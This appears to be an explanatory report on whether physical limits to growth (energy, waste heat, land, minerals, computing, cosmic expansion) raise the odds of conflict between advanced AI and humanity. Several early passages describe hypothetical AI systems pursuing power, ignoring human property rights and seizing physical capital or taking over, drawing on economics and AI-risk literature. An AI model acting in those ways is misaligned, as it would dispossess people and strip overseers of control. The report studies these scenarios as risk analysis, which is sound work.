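# Do physical limits to growth make conflict between advanced AI and humanity more likely?

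## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for generations, but it runs on finite amounts of energy, matter and land, so its use of them cannot keep doubling forever. Some writers on artificial intelligence worry that if growth stops while humans and powerful AI systems depend on the same supplies, the two may fight over them.

In this report, advanced AI means what economists call transformative AI, systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people can and so could run an economy without human labor. Such systems would still need electricity, minerals and somewhere to put their machines.

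Some academic economists take this possibility seriously. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys taxes and transfers that could spread the gains from automation. In one of its scenarios, AI systems control the proceeds of their own work and build up capital alongside humans. As long as they respect human property, they take nothing from anyone, although the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero. But on a finite planet, the two economies may come into "a conflict for scarce resources such as energy, land or minerals", and a sufficiently capable AI might then ignore human property rights and take all physical capital. A footnote exempts an AI economy that operates entirely in space. The paper discusses this danger in a few sentences, without a model, so it does not demonstrate that the conflict would occur. Its policy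 analysis assumes that humanity avoids the danger.

Two of the three authors, Growiec and Prettner, are blunter in an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They reason that maximizing almost any goal takes more and more energy, that the supply is finite, that humans need energy too, and that after a takeover the AI decides who gets it. This can go badly for people even if the AI is not hostile to them, as long as its objectives differ from theirs.

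### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument from limits to conflict looks like this:

1. Growth is bounded.
2. Without growth, one side's gain is the other side's loss.
3. Advanced AI would want what humans hold.
4. Such a rivalry ends in conflict and not in a settlement.

All four have to hold. If one fails, AI and humans might still fight, but the end of growth would not be the reason.

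The idea that limits to growth set interests against each other is easy to find in the literature. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky describes a possible future of stagnation, in which the economy reaches its maximum size and everyone's concern becomes how to divide what exists. He does not think this is the most likely future, since growth might also explode or collapse. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on AI and cooperation, gives the simplest version of the idea: two actors share a fixed total, so one can hold more only if the other holds less. Whether their interests are that opposed in practice depends on what they care about.

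The premise that AI would want what humans hold rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that more resources and power usually help an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes this idea by asking whether an agent with randomly generated goals would probably pursue power. Tarsney's answer is a qualified yes. Power helps with most goals, but in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without first knowing its goals, so the result often predicts little. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that worries people.

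Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that AI systems would not necessarily take power just because it would be useful to them. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but that doesn't mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems must care so little about the consequences that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorem establishes this. Thorstad's case for expecting restraint is weaker than this criticism. It rests partly on the fact that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, but a refusal in a chat is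 poor evidence of what an agent would do if it could actually gain power.

Most rivalries do not end in conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both sides could prefer a deal to fighting. Goldstein still thinks war between AI and humanity is a serious danger, because each side would struggle to judge the other's strength and to trust its promises, which are different problems from a shortage of resources.

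Two claims related to the argument support opposite conclusions. One is that abundance makes it easy for AI to spare humans. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources AI systems would eventually command, so an AI that cared about humans even slightly might do it. The other is that growth itself raises the danger. Goldstein points out that human expectations of peace formed in a world of slow growth and may not survive a rival whose power grows explosively. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, an essay from campaigners for a steady-state economy, relays one writer's hope that limits to growth will be a salvation.

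### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so the yearly increase gets bigger as the total does. Its doubling time depends only on that percentage and, for modest rates, is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. After 70 years it is four times its original size, and after 350 years, or ten doublings, about a thousand times.

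Karnofsky projects the same 2% growth over 8,200 years, which is less time than agricultural civilization has already lasted. The economy would then be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Faster growth would reach this limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could continue doing so for about 250 years at most, and one that doubled every month for about 20 years.

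The arithmetic also gives the date at which use of a resource meets a ceiling. Suppose yearly use starts at D and grows at a steady rate r, and the ceiling is C. Use after t years is D × e^(rt), and setting that equal to C gives

t = ln(C/D) / r.

The time exponential growth takes to reach a physical limit increases only with the logarithm of that limit. At 2% a year, doubling the limit adds 35 years, and making it a thousand times as high adds 350. Growing five times as fast cuts the time to a fifth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) make this point about electricity in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They think AI could raise the growth of demand from 3% a year to 15%, which would cut the doubling time from about 23 years to under five. But they take the growth rate as given, and in practice rising prices could slow demand well before it reached any physical limit.

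### Rival goods, and three things "bounded" can mean

Finite energy and land do not alone determine how far an economy can grow, because much of what people value is not made of energy or land. *The Economics of Ideas* defines a good as rival when one person's use of it prevents another person from using it. Land and a kilowatt-hour of electricity are rival. A design or a proof is non-rival, because any number of people can use it at once. An AI can use a human's proof without depriving the human of it, but it cannot use the human's electricity that way.

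Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. *Paul Romer* (Charles Jones, 2019) reviews this history. Elsewhere, Jones illustrates the difference with sand. Sand was always worth something to beachgoers, glass-blowers and children. Then someone worked out how to turn it into computer chips, and this non-rival recipe gave the same rival material a new and far more valuable use.

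"Growth is bounded" can mean that there is a resource ceiling, a limit on how much energy, matter or space an economy can use whatever its technology. It can also mean that there is a ceiling on the value of output. This second claim is much stronger, because it implies that past some point no new medicine, design or song could raise the total worth of what the economy produces. A resource ceiling does not obviously imply a value ceiling. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports that readers of the atoms calculation disagreed on this point. Some thought growth would obviously have to slow long before the economy reached the size in that calculation. Others saw no reason why creativity could not keep raising the quality of life without ever more material.

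People also say that growth is ending when they mean only that the growth rate is falling. That is a weaker claim than saying either ceiling exists. An economy of 100 that adds 2 every year grows by 2% at first, by 1% once it reaches 200, and by 0.2% at 1,000. Its growth rate approaches zero even though its size increases without limit.

Something like this may describe actual economies. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) finds that productivity (output from given amounts of labor and capital) has risen by steps of roughly constant size over long stretches, where standard theory expects constant percentages. Its model predicts ever larger gains in living standards even as growth rates converge to zero. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) reports strong evidence for the additive pattern in the United States. This evidence comes from economies that depend on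 human workers and researchers, so it may not apply to one that AI runs. But it does show why a declining growth rate is not enough to support the argument about conflict, since there is still something extra to divide each year and both sides can gain. A resource ceiling removes that extra only for the rival goods it covers.

### Conflict, dispossession and ordinary competition

Conflict here means AI systems and humans using force or sabotage against each other. Goldstein uses the word more broadly, for any clash of goals, and keeps "war" for large-scale, sustained violence. Dispossession means that humans lose the resources they live on, whether by force or without it, for instance if AI-run firms outbid people for land. Redwood Research makes a similar distinction. It defines an AI takeover as a seizure of power and excludes power that AI systems acquire through payment or trade, provided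 they largely keep their side of the deals. Much competition involves neither conflict nor dispossession. When a data center outbids a smelter for electricity, for example, nearby households pay higher bills but otherwise live as before.

A limit can affect these outcomes differently. Dispossession is the clearest case, and the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe helps to show why. Suppose humans and AI systems each own capital worth 100, and the AI holding then grows to 9,900 while the human one stays the same. The human share has fallen from half to 1%, yet humans own exactly as much as before. Now suppose the asset is land, fixed at 200 units. A human share of 1% then means 2 units instead of 100. People can keep a steady living on a vanishing share only while the total grows. The land can change hands without violence, since people may sell it willingly and regret the sale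 only when they need somewhere to live.

Under market competition, a limit usually raises prices, which hurts buyers, benefits owners, and gives everyone a reason to use less or find a substitute. It is harder to tell whether a limit makes conflict more or less likely. Scarcity makes each hectare or power plant more valuable to whoever wins it, but it also makes destroying one in the fight a greater loss. Market competition can also turn into conflict. Growiec and colleagues imagine rivalry over scarce inputs leading an AI to seize them, but people might be the ones to use force if they saw themselves gradually being outbid for their land.

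### What "more likely" compares

The claim that limits make conflict more likely compares a world close to its limits with one that has higher limits or faster growth. For the comparison to be fair, the AI must have the same goals and the same power in both worlds. Otherwise, a danger that comes from the AI's goals or power could be blamed on the limits. For example, an AI that wants all available energy and can win a conflict without losses would take everything in both worlds, so the limits don't make that conflict more likely.

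Growiec and Prettner's own model is a good test. They write the probability of "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are out of line with human flourishing, and p₄ the chance that an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them when they later go wrong. If each of the four is one half, the formula gives about 19%. No term in the formula represents the size of the resource ceiling or the rate of growth, and the model assumes that energy will be plentiful enough not to hold growth back. Growiec and Prettner use finite energy to help explain why a misaligned AI in charge would be fatal. A tighter limit would make things worse only if it changed one of the four probabilities or what a misaligned AI does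 once it has control.

A higher ceiling is also a different change from faster growth. Faster growth under the same ceiling gives both sides more to share for a while, but uses up the remaining room for growth sooner. Holding the AI's power equal across the two worlds is also somewhat artificial, since fast growth would probably make AI systems more powerful sooner, which is what people who fear growth have in mind. Doing so isolates the effect of scarcity, but leaves out growth's effect on the balance of power between the two sides, which could work in the opposite direction.

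## How far energy use, computing and expansion can grow

Energy use is the easiest kind of growth to check for physical limits, because physicists know quite accurately how much power Earth receives from the Sun and how it sheds that power. The world used a little over 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), which is an average of 19 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* implies slightly more, close to 20 TW. Twenty is a good round number, and small errors in it hardly matter, because starting 10% lower would delay any ceiling by only about four years at ordinary growth rates.

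### How long energy use could keep growing

Earth intercepts about 174,000 TW of sunlight. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of it. The planet absorbs the other 120,000 TW or so, which is 6,000 times what people use. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^14 TW, roughly two billion times what Earth intercepts.

Turning those ceilings into dates takes a growth rate. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses 2.3% a year, partly because it makes energy use grow tenfold each century and partly because it fits the historical record. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, which comes to 2.4% a year. At the other extreme, economists often call growth explosive once it passes 30% a year. Starting from 20 TW, the logarithm formula gives these times:

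| Energy use reaches | Multiple of today's use | At 2.3% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1,200 TW) | 60 | 180 years | 16 years |
| 10% of absorbed sunlight (12,000 TW) | 600 | 280 years | 24 years |
| All absorbed sunlight (120,000 TW) | 6,000 | 380 years | 33 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1,340 years | 117 years |

Murphy uses calculations like these to show that blind extrapolation is absurd, and expects energy use to level off or decline much sooner. Energy use grew by between 1.3% and 1.7% in 2025, depending on the estimate. The 30% column needs even more caution, because it would mean adding 6 TW in the first year, and the world added only about a quarter of a terawatt in 2025.

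Solar power, however, already grows that fast. Its output rose by about 30% in 2025, from a base of roughly 0.3 TW. If it kept up that pace, it would match all of today's energy use in about 16 years and reach 1,200 TW in a little over 30, but the growth of most technologies slows long before that.

Even a huge stock of fuel would not sustain growth in energy use for long. Nachtrieb and Smith consider deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. The oceans hold enough to supply about 10^31 joules, which would last more than ten billion years at today's rate of energy use but less than 900 years if use grew 2.3% a year. The heat from burning it would become a problem long before it ran out.

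### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. A data center turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a car does the same through friction and braking. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate: a surface at temperature T (measured from absolute zero, in kelvins) radiates σT⁴ watts per square meter, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. The planet settles at the temperature where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

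(S/4)(1 − A) + q = σT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square meter, and A is the share of it that Earth reflects, 30%. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun. The last term on the left, q, is the waste heat from human activity, averaged over Earth's whole surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square meter today.

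Without waste heat, the left side is 238 watts per square meter, and T is 255 kelvins (−18°C), the temperature at which Earth radiates to space. Greenhouse gases keep the ground about 33 degrees warmer.

Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, about 2.4 watts per square meter, would raise Earth's radiating temperature of 255 kelvin by about 0.6 degrees. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so radiating 1% more heat requires a temperature increase of only about a quarter of a percent.

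Feedbacks would add to that warming, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds a bit under 4 watts per square meter, eventually warms the planet by about 3 degrees. At that rate, 2.4 watts per square meter would eventually cause nearly 2 degrees of warming. IGCC, a project that updates the main climate indicators every year, estimates that all human influences together now add 3.10 watts per square meter. Even without emitting any carbon, an economy using 1,200 TW of nuclear energy would therefore add about three quarters as much as all human influences do now.

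Larger amounts of waste heat would be dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite ecological modeling in which rapid warming of about 6 degrees could collapse global biodiversity, and work on heat stress in which 12 degrees of warming would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. In their own simple model, waste heat would cause 6 degrees of warming at around 10,000 TW and 12 degrees at around 21,000 TW. The model leaves out feedbacks, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

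In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) consider a runaway greenhouse, a point of no return at which evaporating water traps enough heat to evaporate still more. The increase in sunlight needed to trigger it ranges from 10% to more than 21% across climate models. If waste heat acts like extra sunlight, energy use growing at 2.3% a year would trigger it in about 300 years, and doubling the threshold would change the date little. At 30% growth, the same calculation gives about 25 years.

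The growth rate matters much more. Abbot and Malani calculate that if the population is stable, and incomes and efficiency keep improving as they have since 1965, power use would grow by only 0.53% a year. The limit would then be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. They also point out that the limit applies only to energy people use on Earth.

Nachtrieb and Smith give the most alarming date for the heat limit. They define a "Kelvin limit", at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post that quotes their paper at length, reports that energy use growing at 15% a year would reach this limit in 67 years. That figure requires a starting point of about 20 TW, so it assumes that all of the world's energy use grows as fast as that of data centers. Data centers use about 0.05 TW, and growth from that level would take a little over a century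 to reach the same limit.

Their starting share for AI, 1.5% of the world's electricity, is also too high. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives 1% to 1.5% for all data centers and only a tenth to a fifth of that for AI. Exponential growth makes up for such errors within a few decades, so their main point still holds. But the boiling point is an odd choice of limit, since people would die at much lower temperatures.

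### Why solar power on the ground is different

Coal, uranium and deuterium release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it is extra heat. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because the sunlight they collect would have missed Earth. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was already arriving, most of which would have become heat anyway.

Solar panels are usually dark, so they absorb some sunlight that Earth would have reflected back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel, which reflects nothing and converts all the light it absorbs into power, would add heat equal to 30% of the power it delivers, because Earth would have reflected 30% of that light.

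Real panels do worse. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light, turns 20% into electricity and stands on pale ground that reflected 30%. The site absorbs an extra 20% of the incoming light, so each watt of electricity comes with one watt of extra heat. That is much less than the three or so watts of heat a nuclear plant typically releases per watt of electricity, but about the same as power beamed from space, or only a little less. The result depends on the panel's efficiency and location. A 50% efficient panel on the same ground would add only 0.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity, and panels floating on the dark ocean might add almost none.

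Warming would limit the use of even perfect solar panels. If they covered the whole planet and absorbed all the sunlight that Earth now reflects, the surface would warm by about 27 degrees, before counting climate feedbacks.

In an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman imagines a machine economy that captures 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. This is at least 10,000 TW, or more than a million watts for every person alive. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, that much power could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person.

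If nuclear plants supplied the 10,000 TW, their heat would warm Earth by about 6 degrees, even if no energy were wasted. Ideal solar panels would cause slightly less than 2 degrees of warming. Shulman acknowledges that too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans. The proposed remedy is to move industries that produce information off the planet. For example, a computer in orbit can send a drug design to Earth by radio and release its heat into space.

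### Land, minerals and build times

Solar power mostly avoids the heat problem but takes up a lot of land. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, about 180 watts of sunlight reach each square meter of Earth's surface. A 20% efficient panel turns that into 36 watts. At that rate, 1,200 TW would require 33 million square kilometers of panels, an area larger than Africa and more than a fifth of all land. Shulman's 10,000 TW would require nearly twice Earth's land area.

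More efficient solar panels would help up to a point. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the efficiency of current cells at about 20% and the absolute limit for any solar device at about 70%. Collecting sunlight at sea would help more. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives. Still, long before an economy growing sixtyfold ran out of energy, it would have to either use up land or heat the planet, and people need both land and a livable temperature.

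Minerals could become scarce even earlier. Murphy names copper, cobalt and lithium as materials whose known reserves may not provide centuries of easy supply. Today's solar farms use several tonnes of copper per megawatt of peak capacity, and they need five or six times as much capacity as the average power they deliver because the Sun is often low or absent. Supplying 1,200 TW this way would take tens of billions of tonnes of copper, and known reserves are about one billion tonnes.

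But reserves are only what companies have found and can mine profitably at today's prices. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and Shulman argues that abundant energy and better mining technology would let people use poorer ores, as they have so far whenever someone predicted that a mineral would run out. A copper shortage would probably make the expansion slower and more expensive, but it would not set a ceiling the way heat does.

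The speed of construction limits how fast an economy can grow, rather than its final size. Shulman cites studies in which the best solar panels, in sunny places, take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. Even if a solar-powered economy used all its energy to make more panels, its power supply could double only every five or six months. Building new panel factories would slow growth further.

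Shulman nonetheless thinks that solar technology could improve by roughly another factor of ten, and that doubling every month is therefore achievable. Part of the evidence is that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to around $1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices also fall when factories get bigger and labor gets cheaper, which have little to do with how much energy it takes to make a panel.

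According to the same interview, TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $70 billion in revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion in buildings and equipment. Duplicating its factories would therefore have taken almost a year and a half of revenue, even with no other expenses. Shulman argues that chips able to do skilled work would be worth far more than they cost today, so buyers would pay for much faster construction. His argument explains how the construction could be funded, but not how quickly anyone could make the machines that make the chips.

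Living things show that much faster copying is possible. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated industry, says this is partly because small objects have more surface for their mass and can take in materials faster. Very small machines might also copy themselves faster for this reason. But cyanobacteria grow in water that already contains dissolved nutrients, while an industrial economy has to mine, refine and transport its materials.

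For now, more ordinary problems are delaying growth. The Energy Institute warns in its review that power grids and storage are not growing as fast as the generation they serve. An economy growing at 30% a year would presumably meet many such bottlenecks, and some would hurt both humans and machines well before either came near the limits on sunlight or heat.

### How much computing a joule can buy

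A ceiling on energy need not mean an equally close ceiling on computing, because computers can still become far more efficient. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Erasure requires this energy because it reduces the possible states of an unknown bit from two to one, and the laws of thermodynamics require heat released into the surroundings to offset that reduction.

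Forethought, a research group, uses this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. It assumes that a basic calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. It puts the chips of early 2025 at about 10^13, which leaves room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. Even if the chips of 2026 were three times more efficient, they could still improve about a million-fold.

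Getting all of that would take new kinds of hardware. Forethought cites an estimate that current chip technology could improve only about 200-fold. It suggests, based on a rougher calculation, that better software could multiply the useful work from each unit of computing by about a trillion. If either estimate is even roughly right, AI systems could become much more capable long after their energy supply stops growing.

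Forethought also estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, and that AI's share of electricity could increase a hundredfold. But 3,000 times today's use is 60,000 TW, half of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even with ideal panels, capturing that much would warm the surface by about 10 degrees before counting climate feedbacks. Forethought deliberately sets human constraints aside, so its limit is for running chips. The limit would be much lower if people still had to be able to live on the planet.

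Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and computers do not have to erase very much. Ordinary logic gates discard information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and gives out one, and three different input pairs produce an output of 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to recover its inputs. In the 1970s the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to build whole computations this way. The computer works out an answer while keeping its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns its working memory to a blank state without erasing anything. Only the copied answer takes energy to erase, once it is no longer needed.

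In principle, there is no known minimum energy per calculation. In practice, reversible circuits waste less energy the more slowly they run, and they need extra memory and time. Fixing random errors also erases information, which takes energy. A civilization short of energy could still compute more by building many slow machines, but these would need more material and space, which are also scarce.

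Computers far from the Sun could also do more computation per joule. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvins could erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth does not help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves, but computers in deep space would not need one because their surroundings are already cold.

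Physics also limits how fast matter can compute. A system with energy E can make at most 2E/πħ distinct changes of state per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy and found a limit of about 10^51 operations per second on 10^31 bits. Nobody expects to build such a machine, which would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees. *The future of growth* (2017), an essay arguing that growth must slow soon, quotes Lloyd's estimate that computing power doubling every two years would reach this limit in about 250 years. If it doubled every six months, it would take under 70 years. The same essay quotes the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who considered the whole universe instead of one kilogram. They found that no civilization could keep doubling its computing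 power at the historical pace for more than 600 years, even if it spread at the speed of light.

### Expansion at the speed of light

Leaving Earth removes the heat limit and multiplies the available sunlight by about two billion. Cooling would still take some effort, because machines in space can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square meter from each side, so every megawatt of computing would need about 1,100 square meters of radiator, though space has plenty of room for them.

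At 30% annual growth, the Sun's whole output would meet the economy's energy needs for 117 years. The economy would be doubling every 2.6 years, but the nearest other star is more than four light-years away, so machines would have to set out for it years before the economy needed the extra energy.

Setting out earlier only helps for a while. Suppose a civilization spreads in every direction at the speed of light, c, and uses everything it reaches immediately. After t years it occupies a sphere with volume

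V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

The yearly increase is 4πc³t², and dividing this by V gives a growth rate of 3/t. The volume is growing by 30% a year after 10 years, 3% after 100 years, and 0.3% after 1,000 years. After about 130 years, even this impossibly fast expansion would be too slow to support growth of 2.3% a year. The civilization gains more territory each year, but the gain shrinks toward zero as a share of what it already has.

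Actual growth would be slower because our galaxy is a fairly flat disc. Once the expansion extended beyond the disc's thickness, it would reach new stars mainly at its edges, and the growth rate would be closer to 2/t. Crossing the whole galaxy would take tens of thousands of years or more, but Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the Milky Way only about 1,100 years after it had required all of the Sun's.

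A growth rate of 3/t does fall to zero, but it never stops the total from increasing. What does that is the expansion of the universe. The space between distant galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. For a rough calculation, suppose that all distances grow as e^(Ht), where H is a constant. A traveler moving at light speed covers less and less of today's map each year, because the map itself keeps getting bigger. Measured in today's distances, everything the traveler can ever cover adds up to

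∫ c e^(−Ht) dt = c/H,

taken from now until the end of time. The sum is finite. With today's rate of expansion it comes to about 14 billion light-years, and a fuller calculation, in which H falls somewhat further before it levels off, gives roughly 17 billion. Galaxies farther away than that are out of reach for good, however long anyone travels. Those within reach are only about one in twenty of the galaxies in the observable universe.

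A limited region contains a limited supply of energy that can do useful work. *Exponentials vs the universe*, an essay that follows economic growth to its physical limits, calls this supply negentropy and treats it as the only truly non-renewable resource. Once growth had reached those limits, even an economy of constant size would gradually use up what remained. But most plans for using the supply could extend over an enormous time, and nobody would have to decide this century how to divide it.

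### When the limits would arrive

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a species whose energy use grows exponentially, in which it makes its planet uninhabitable, stops growing, or moves its energy use into space. At ordinary growth rates, humanity would have well over a century to choose among them. Explosive growth would shorten that to decades, and it could begin in just one part of the economy. Data centers use 0.05 TW today, and if that grew by 30% a year, it would reach 1,200 TW in 38 years. The IEA reports that their electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025. At that rate, reaching 1,200 TW would take 64 years, which is within the lifetime of many people alive today.

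Chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so an AI economy could keep growing after Earth had become too hot for humans. It would lose some efficiency, because hot air cools equipment badly and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, rises with temperature, but the loss would not be catastrophic. Since humans can tolerate much less heat than AI, the two could disagree about how far growth on Earth should go, even with plenty of energy for both.

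How long such a disagreement could last depends on when industry in space becomes practical. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would go from 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs to all of it in about 18 years. If most new power plants and data centers were going into orbit by then, humans and AI could avoid the limit on Earth, and the next limit, the Sun's output, would be decades away. If space industry developed later, the economy would have to stop growing or overheat the planet while people still lived there.

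## Whether output can keep growing when energy use cannot

An economy's output equals the energy it uses multiplied by the value it gets from each unit of energy. Once energy use stops growing, output can still grow as long as people or machines keep finding ways to get more value from each joule. Economists and physicists have argued for fifty years about how long that could last, and much of the argument is about how easily other things can replace energy.

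### When a fixed input caps output

Economists often describe production with this formula:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, E is energy, and X is everything else that goes into production, such as machines and labor. The number a sets X's weight, and r, which must be below 1, measures how easily X can replace energy. Suppose E stays at 1 forever while X keeps growing.

If r is below 0, X is a poor substitute for energy. As X grows, X^r shrinks toward zero and output approaches a cap of (1 − a)^(1/r) × E. With a = 0.9, r = −1 and E = 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.9/X + 0.1). Output is 1 when X is 1 and about 5.3 when X is 10, and it stays below 10 however large X becomes.

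If r is above 0, X is a good substitute for energy, and output grows without limit as X grows. With r = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = (0.9√X + 0.1)², which gives 8.7 when X is 10 and 83 when X is 100. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = X^a × E^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. Output has no cap in this case either, but it would be zero without energy.

The table also shows the share of total income that goes to the owners of energy, assuming competitive markets in which the price of each input equals the value of the output that one more unit of it would add.

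| X | Poor substitutes (r = −1) | Cobb-Douglas (r = 0) | Good substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output 1, energy share 10% | output 1, energy share 10% | output 1, energy share 10% |
| 10 | 5.3, 53% | 7.9, 10% | 8.7, 3.4% |
| 100 | 9.2, 92% | 63, 10% | 83, 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.9, 99% | 501, 10% | 816, 0.35% |

Better technology can raise the cap. If engineers get twice as much useful work from each joule, the cap doubles, just as it would if E doubled. Some technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, Murphy notes, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Computing, however, could become about a million times more efficient.

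### Substitution against entropy

Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz built models of this kind in 1974. They assumed a finite stock of some resource, such as oil, whose use would have to fall toward zero. This is a harder constraint than a fixed flow of energy. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) explains why Solow chose the Cobb-Douglas case, which lies between two others. If an economy can produce without the resource, there is no problem to study. If there is a limit to how much output each barrel can yield, a finite stock yields a finite total, and consumption must eventually fall. In the Cobb-Douglas case, Solow found that a constant population could keep up its consumption forever, provided that capital had a larger exponent in the formula than the resource did.

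Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. Consumption per person can then hold steady if the rate of progress, divided by the resource's exponent, exceeds the rate of population growth. With an exponent of 0.1, progress of just over 0.2% a year would offset population growth of 2%. The result depends on a strong assumption about how well other inputs can replace the resource, which Solow stated openly. *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) takes its title from Solow's line "The world can, in effect, get along without natural resources", but Solow's preceding sentence limits the claim to the case where substitution is very easy.

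Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who had turned against this style of theory, replied that production has to obey thermodynamics. An economy turns energy that can do work into waste heat, so it cannot use the same energy twice. More capital can reduce the material wasted in making a product, but it cannot replace the material that goes into the product itself. His former student Herman Daly compared the Solow-Stiglitz economy to a kitchen where the cook makes a cake a thousand times bigger with no extra ingredients, by stirring faster and using bigger bowls and ovens.

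The cake argument holds if output is measured by weight. Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, replies that economists measure output by the value of the services it provides. Drink cans hold the same amount with much less aluminum than they used to, and pocket calculators replaced many pounds of machinery. Even Robert Ayres, an ecological economist, doubted that a given amount of material could provide only a finite amount of service. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for many physical tasks, but it doesn't determine how much economic value a joule can produce. Solow and Stiglitz chose their formula largely because it was easy to work with.

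The available data did not settle the matter. Estimates from the 1970s suggested that capital was a good substitute for resources, but Stiglitz conceded that a pessimist could expect substitution to get harder as resources became scarcer. He also said that the models describe only the next 50 to 60 years and that nobody takes their infinite horizon seriously. That is a reasonable defense at ordinary growth rates, but an AI economy growing at 30% a year could go from today's energy use to the planet's limits within that time, so it would soon be far outside the conditions the models were meant for.

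### How far ideas can go

Paul Romer's theory of non-rival ideas offers a reason to expect value per joule to keep rising. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer also compares the economy to a kitchen, but credits growth to better recipes rather than more cooking. One of his examples is a coffee cup redesigned so that one lid fits every size, which saves a shop time and storage without using more of anything. He calculates that there are 330 billion ways to combine four chemical elements in simple proportions, and that laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. He counts each mixture 24 times, once for each order in which the elements can be listed, so the real figure is nearer 40,000 years. That is still a very long time, and four-element mixtures are a tiny part of what people could try.

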